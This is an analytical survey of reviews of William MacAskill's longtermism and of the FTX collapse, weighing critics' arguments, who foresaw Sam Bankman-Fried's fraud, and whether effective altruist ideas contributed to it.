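The New Republic's reviewer also accuses longtermists of "billionaire politics" and makes a physical argument that the other critics don't. MacAskill fears technological stagnation and wants growth to continue, but the reviewer says the Earth doesn't have the resources for it. The evidence includes the geologist Simon Michaux's estimate that replacing fossil fuels would require 940 million tons of nickel, which would take 400 years to mine at current capacity.

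No direct reply to this review has turned up. The nickel figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because mining capacity can grow, and a tenfold increase would cut the 400 years to 40. The damage from so much mining is a stronger objection, and the reviewer describes Indigenous communities in Ecuador who were already fighting it.

The reviewer's criticism is stronger on climate change. MacAskill finds it hard to see how burning 300 years' worth of fossil fuels and warming the world by 7 to 9.5 degrees Celsius could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation. He cites conflict researchers who rate climate as a small cause of war. But nobody has studied a war in a world that much hotter, so their findings may not apply. The charge of "nonchalance" goes too far, however, because the reviewer also notes that MacAskill recommends giving 10 percent of one's income to groups such as the Clean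 Air Task Force.

The reviewer also repeats an older complaint, that effective altruists treat symptoms without changing the institutions that cause them. Mouser (2023), in *Mutual Aid as Effective Altruism*, calls this the "firefighter's treadmill". A trial can show whether free bed nets reduce malaria, but it probably won't show whether they also ease the pressure on a government to eradicate the disease. Mouser would keep the charities and add political organising, but admits that the value of deep political change is very hard to estimate.

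### Predicting the next million years

Barton Swaim, in *The Wall Street Journal*, doubted MacAskill's competence, finding it "mildly amusing" that a 35-year-old who had spent his life on campuses thought he knew enough to pronounce on humanity's next million years. *City Journal*'s reviewer, who acknowledges also being a 35-year-old campus-dweller, calls the remark unfair.

The objection raises a serious question about prediction, which the reviewer answers in several ways. Not knowing how likely an asteroid is to hit is no reason to stop caring about it. Every political programme depends on predictions, and some predictions about the distant future are easy, such as that a large impact would make extinction more likely. For acting in ignorance, MacAskill also recommends choosing actions that suit many possible futures, keeping options open, and learning more.

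The asteroid example is the best of these answers. The comparison with ordinary politics is weaker because a government can see within a few years whether a vaccination campaign has worked and can change course if it hasn't, while nobody alive today will see how a plan for the year 3000 turns out.

The reviewer then objects to MacAskill's hopes of improving humanity's values. Engineers can demonstrate that a new machine works, but a visitor from the future would struggle to prove to us that future morals are better than ours, and we might find them horrifying. This weakens the case for promoting particular values today, which Piper says is unusually important to MacAskill. It weakens his warning against locking in any one set of values less, since that warning assumes we may be wrong.

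### The favourable reception

The sceptics were not typical of the book's reception. Piper reports that the book debuted on the *New York Times* bestseller list, and Oliver Burkeman, reviewing it in *The Guardian*, found it thrilling. Even *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a hostile essay in *Radical Philosophy*, describes the media attention as "largely positive" and dates the change in mood to FTX's bankruptcy. Alexander wrote openly about the publicity in *Book Review*, joking that if the point of a book is a public relations campaign, MacAskill is the greatest English writer since Shakespeare.

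### How Szalai compares

Mouser lists Szalai's 2022 essay as *How Sam Bankman-Fried Put Effective Altruism on the Defensive*, dated 9 December 2022, and cites it for the report that MacAskill drew Bankman-Fried, then an undergraduate, into the movement. The table uses her 2025 review instead because a single reported fact isn't enough to compare arguments.

| Objection | Other critics | Szalai in 2025 |
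|---|---|---|
| Longtermism serves the interests of rich backers | Emba, The New Republic, Carnegie Council | Yes; she says it lends them "scholarly legitimacy" |
| It draws attention away from people alive now | Emba, The New Republic, Democracy Journal | Yes |
| Tiny probabilities multiplied by vast populations give absurd results | The New Republic | Yes; this is her main argument against longtermism |
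| The public version hides a more radical one | Salon, Democracy Journal, The New Republic | No |
| Endless growth is physically impossible | The New Republic | Only in passing |
| Its followers expect either paradise or ruin | Torres, quoted in The New Republic | Yes, about AI's champions and doomsayers |
| Fear of death lies behind it | None directly | Yes |

Szalai's most distinctive points are about the fear of death and the case against settling Mars, which she takes from Becker. Lewis-Kraus comes close to the point about death when he says he can see how comforting it would be, when everything seems awful, to take refuge in thinking about the end of the world. One forum reader thought he had this backwards, because extinction is much harder to contemplate than a terrible but limited disaster. This objection works better against Lewis-Kraus than against Szalai, since someone who dreads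 extinction may well be afraid of dying too.

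## The FTX collapse and the question of foresight

In 2022, several critics objected to how much effective altruism relied on technology billionaires. In November of that year, one of those billionaires, Sam Bankman-Fried, lost his company, FTX, and turned out to have been taking its customers' money. Most of the critics had not predicted this, since some wrote after the collapse and most of the others warned about something other than fraud.

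### Bankman-Fried's ties to the movement

In 2012 MacAskill had lunch with Sam Bankman-Fried, then an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and encouraged him to earn money and donate it instead of volunteering his time. Bankman-Fried took the advice, and after graduating in 2014 he worked at Jane Street, a trading firm, and gave about half his salary to charity. He spent a few weeks of 2017 as director of development at the Centre for Effective Altruism, then founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, with a colleague from the Centre. In 2019 he started FTX, which he said he did to build a fortune and give away 99 percent of it.

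The FTX Future Fund opened in 2022 and had made 262 grants and investments by June, MIT Technology Review reported. By September it had committed about $160 million. In *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2026), a review for the legal website Lawfare, Peter Beck writes that $33 million of this went to groups connected with MacAskill, one of the fund's advisers. The philosopher Alice Crary gives figures in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* that add up to about $36 million, most of it for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy. Either amount is at least a fifth of the total.

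FTX should have kept its customers' deposits safe, but Alameda got hold of them in two ways. FTX gave Alameda an almost unlimited line of credit on the exchange without asking for collateral. And before FTX had its own bank account, customers' dollars went to Alameda, which took about $8 billion of them. In early November 2022, a leaked balance sheet made customers doubt that the two companies were sound. They rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX couldn't pay. MacAskill and the rest of the Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy.

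On 2 November 2023 a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts of fraud, conspiracy and money laundering. Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison on 28 March 2024. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reports that he lost his appeal on 12 June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon. He has since asked the Supreme Court to review the conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*.

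### Who saw it coming

To count as foresight, a text should have appeared before November 2022 and named a specific danger that then came about. A general warning about rich donors' influence is not a warning about fraud, since an honest billionaire can distort a movement's priorities and stolen money can fund excellent research.

Szalai published her essay in December 2022, four weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, and her review of Becker's book more than two years later, so she could explain the collapse but not predict it. Nobody appears to have credited her with foresight.

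Dave Karpf published *Against Jackpot-Longtermism* in his newsletter in August 2022, before FTX collapsed. The "jackpot" comes from the novelist William Gibson, who imagined a slow series of droughts, crop failures and other disasters that kills 80 percent of humanity and leaves the survivors with marvellous technology. Karpf feared that longtermism would teach billionaires to accept such a future on the grounds that humanity would eventually recover. He also argued that, from a longtermist perspective, it doesn't matter whether Tesla mistreats its factory workers or Palantir, a data-analysis company, lies about what its products can predict.

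That last example comes fairly close to foresight, since Karpf described an excuse for corporate dishonesty three months before FTX failed. But the billionaires he discussed were Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Jeff Bezos. He did not mention Bankman-Fried, FTX or fraud, and his essay gave FTX customers no particular reason to withdraw their money.

MIT Technology Review was more suspicious of crypto in October 2022. Its report opened with Carrick Flynn, a congressional candidate in Oregon. A political committee set up by Bankman-Fried had supported him with $11 million, and one constituent called him "Mr. Creepy Funds". The reporter asked why the wealthy should decide where money goes, especially if they had extracted it from workers or the public, as some crypto executives may have done. But the complaint was about exploitation and unaccountable power, and the reporter repeated Bankman-Fried's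 plan to give away up to $1 billion by the end of the year without asking whether he had the money.

Carla Zoe Cremer, whom Alameda had invited to interview for a trading job in 2018, had a better view of the problem. Luke Kemp, who wrote the 2021 paper with her, told MIT Technology Review that a few key funders selected, knowingly or not, for ideas they already liked, so researchers had to speak the funders' language to get ahead. Cremer's proposed reforms would have made the movement less dependent on any single donor, which would have limited the damage when FTX's grants stopped. She deserves credit for identifying that weakness, but her warning was about donors' influence on research, and it would have been right even if Bankman-Fried had been honest.

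Josh Morrison's complaint about "Ponzi-ishness" in Lewis-Kraus's August profile looks uncanny in hindsight, but he was talking about recruitment, not finance.

The warnings that come nearest to passing the test were private. Crary cites a report by the news site Semafor that effective altruists had debated Bankman-Fried's ethics as early as 2018. Lewis-Kraus described a later and more pointed warning in *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity*, published in December 2022. That July, a contributor to a private chat group for senior effective altruists passed on a remark by someone in government who was surprised to find that a person they had been investigating for a crime was a prominent effective altruist. The contributor took the remark to be about Bankman-Fried, and added that he was known in some circles for regularly breaking laws to make money and that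 his reputation might get "much, much worse".

This warning came four months before the bankruptcy, concerned the right man and mentioned law-breaking for profit. But it didn't say what the crime was, nothing in it pointed to customers' deposits, and the contributor presented the matter mainly as a public-relations risk. One effective altruist later defended the leaders for not acting on it, arguing that every prominent person attracts accusations, since even someone who seems ethical in 99.9 percent of his dealings will leave a hundred people with a grievance after 100,000 of them. That is a good reason to discount vague rumours but a weaker one to ignore a remark from an investigator, because somebody could have asked what the investigation was about.

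### Did the ideas help cause the fraud?

Vice ran a headline that called longtermism the ideology that led to the collapse. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, made a more careful case in *The Deaths of Effective Altruism* (2024), which *Wired* published the day before Bankman-Fried's sentencing. Wenar proposed putting Bankman-Fried's "ruinous philosophy on trial" along with the man. He argued that effective altruists concentrate on the expected benefits of their projects and neglect the harm that philanthropy can do. He thought Bankman-Fried's conduct was typical of this way of thinking, not an aberration the movement could disown.

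Expected-value reasoning can certainly encourage reckless bets. Suppose, for illustration, that a trader can repeatedly stake a whole fortune on a bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling it and a 49 percent chance of losing it all. Each bet multiplies the expected fortune by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so each one looks worth taking. After ten bets:

- expected fortune = 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22 times the original
- chance of having anything left = 0.51¹⁰ ≈ 0.1 percent

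Traders who want money for themselves have a reason to stop, because a second billion adds much less to their lives than the first did. A donor who believes that each further dollar does about as much good as the last has less reason to stop. Longtermists are more likely than most people to believe this, because they hope to protect so many future lives.

To justify using customers' deposits, a reckless person must also think it acceptable to take other people's money without permission when enough good might come of it. MacAskill rejects that view. In a tweet after the collapse, quoted in the New Statesman (2023), he wrote that effective altruism emphasises "integrity, honesty and the respect of common-sense moral constraints". He had already endorsed a definition of effective altruism as doing the most good "without violating constraints".

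One weakness in MacAskill's defence is that his warning against naive calculations in *What We Owe the Future* allows for rare exceptions, and a very confident person can always suppose that their case is one of them. He acknowledged that he hadn't heeded concerns that people could misuse his ideas. The New Statesman found his response adequate for a thought experiment but not for real life, where people also wanted to know how much he had known. No statement by him from 2025 or 2026 has turned up that goes further.

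Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol, replied to Wenar's essay. Schliesser (2024), in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, called the essay a "mighty" takedown but also found Pettigrew's criticism "rather sensible". Wenar's comparison between aid and fraud is open to question. Harm done by a charity is usually a side effect that donors didn't intend and may not have known about, whereas the jury found that Bankman-Fried took the deposits knowingly. A reader could accept all of Wenar's complaints about aid and still doubt that they explain what happened at FTX.

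The ideas could only have motivated Bankman-Fried if he believed them. His donations from his Jane Street salary suggest that he did, since he made them long before he was famous. But in a November 2022 interview with Piper, he agreed that his talk of ethics had been "mostly a front". He later said he had meant things like corporate social responsibility, not mosquito nets or pandemic prevention. Rocky Schwartz, who ran the movement's New York group, took the cynical view, telling van Zuylen-Wood (2022) in *Is Effective Altruism Now Defective?* that every bad actor in history has found some generally positive ideology to hide behind.

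Even if she is right, that doesn't clear the movement, because it may have helped Bankman-Fried conceal what he was doing. In *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, written soon after the collapse, Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò and Joshua Stein argue that his reputation as an effective altruist helped him attract investors. It probably also distracted people from his own account of his crypto methods, which industry insiders thought sounded like a Ponzi scheme. Táíwò and Stein conclude that the movement had built a culture that "practically invites" capture by the rich.

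Part of Táíwò and Stein's evidence has little to do with fraud. They note that Open Philanthropy, a large foundation close to the movement, gave $80 million in 2021 to study the risks of advanced AI and $30 million to the Against Malaria Foundation, although malaria had killed 627,000 people the year before. Those figures may show bad priorities, but the money came from a Facebook co-founder and his wife, who are not accused of fraud. Táíwò and Stein are more persuasive about the risk that effective altruists, who specialised in neglected risks, overlooked in their own finances. They point out that fraud at a crypto company was far more likely than the remote catastrophes that effective altruists claimed to know how to manage.

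So did the venture capitalists who backed FTX, as Lewis-Kraus pointed out in December. He did not think effective altruism had created Bankman-Fried. He thought its leaders had behaved about as well as others in their position would have, which was awkward for them because they considered themselves exceptional. He blamed an attitude he found in a message by Rob Wiblin, a senior effective altruist, who was annoyed by the August profile and wrote that "our great virtue is being right". Lewis-Kraus argued that leaders who cared so much about having correct ideas had let Bankman-Fried understand that they wouldn't look closely at his conduct as long as his ideals and money suited them.

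Lewis-Kraus traces this to an old conflict within the movement: effective altruists risk becoming ruthless if they try too hard to do the most good, but have nothing special to offer if they settle for ordinary decency. Dylan Matthews, a Vox journalist who had expected Bankman-Fried to give billions to good causes, reached a similar conclusion that month. In *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022), he mainly blamed the movement's culture rather than longtermism, earning to give or billionaires' money.

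On the EA Forum, some readers of Lewis-Kraus's article were angrier about the leak than about the messages. They said that nobody would speak honestly in private if journalists might print what they said. Others found it odd that people who preached integrity met in secret to discuss who might make them look bad. One reader noticed that much of the leaked discussion was about public relations and little of it was about whether working with a particular donor would be wrong. That is good evidence for Lewis-Kraus's diagnosis, although he chose which messages to quote.

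Stein is gentler in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, which he wrote alone, than in his work with Táíwò. He accuses MacAskill of overrating what longtermists know. MacAskill presents them as early to worry about pandemics, citing a grant that Open Philanthropy made in 2015. Stein, who has postgraduate training in public health, replies that specialists had been warning about pandemics since the mid-1990s, and that President Bush had laid out $7 billion for preparedness in 2005. He sees the same "epistemic hubris" behind FTX, where he thinks investors should have consulted people who understood the business. But he also sees it in frauds unrelated to effective altruism, such as Elizabeth Holmes's blood-testing company Theranos, so he advises against judging MacAskill too harshly.

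Crary thinks the dispute misses the point. Writing in April 2023, before the trial, she called the suspected fraud a "sideshow". She does believe longtermist arithmetic is dangerous, because it could justify almost any means. She grants that many longtermists oppose extreme measures but says they offer few safeguards against them. Her main charge, however, is that longtermists flatter the rich and leave unjust institutions alone, which she says would be just as bad if every donor obeyed the law. This argument has the advantage of not depending on Bankman-Fried's state of mind, but that also means his conviction doesn't support it.

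### The link as writers judge it now

The fullest recent case against the movement is *Stealing the Future* (2025) by David Morris, a financial journalist who was among the first to cover the collapse. He describes the book as "forensic philosophy" and argues that Bankman-Fried learned from effective altruism that the ends justify the means. Beck thinks the thesis matters but Morris doesn't prove it. The book covers so many villains, from Bankman-Fried's parents to Musk and Thiel, that the argument lands "more as a shotgun blast than a precision strike". Beck also thinks Bankman-Fried's taste for gambling, which Morris himself describes, may have driven him at least as much as his philosophy did.

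Beck thinks Morris's best evidence is the 20-minute speech Bankman-Fried made at his sentencing. He showed little remorse and insisted that FTX would have survived if nobody had leaked the balance sheet. Morris takes this to mean that Bankman-Fried still believed his good aims excused him. But Bankman-Fried was denying that he had committed a crime, so he wasn't arguing that good aims justified theft. The speech fits ordinary self-deception at least as well.

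Beck leans towards that explanation, partly because Bankman-Fried has changed his beliefs again. From prison, he has been praising President Trump and explaining online why he became a Republican in 2022. Beck suspects that Bankman-Fried's effective altruism was just as convenient. But the comparison is unfair to the younger Bankman-Fried. A prisoner who wants a pardon has an obvious motive to flatter the president, whereas a junior trader gains much less by giving away half his pay.

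Hostile writers draw the link more confidently. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, says that the movement "produced" Bankman-Fried, and cites the 2012 lunch. The lunch helps explain why he went into finance but not why he stole, since other people have earned to give without defrauding anyone. Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, makes a charge about reputation closer to Táíwò and Stein's. Netflix has dramatised the story in *The Altruists*, a series that Mental Floss' *What Is Effective Altruism?* (2026) introduces to viewers new to the subject.

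The movement's own conduct has also kept attention on the collapse. Manifund, which raises money for effective altruist projects, recently hired Caroline Ellison, the former head of Alameda who pleaded guilty and testified against Bankman-Fried. The appointment caused considerable uproar, according to Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026).

Some insiders now care more about how the movement spent the money than about the fraud. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) fears a return to the "freewheeling" habits of 2022, when funders gave individuals budgets to hand out as they saw fit. He asks which grants did the most harm and says he wishes he had done better. He would also like a proper channel for reporting concerns in the community, but he doesn't know how to build one without discouraging people from speaking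 or acting freely.
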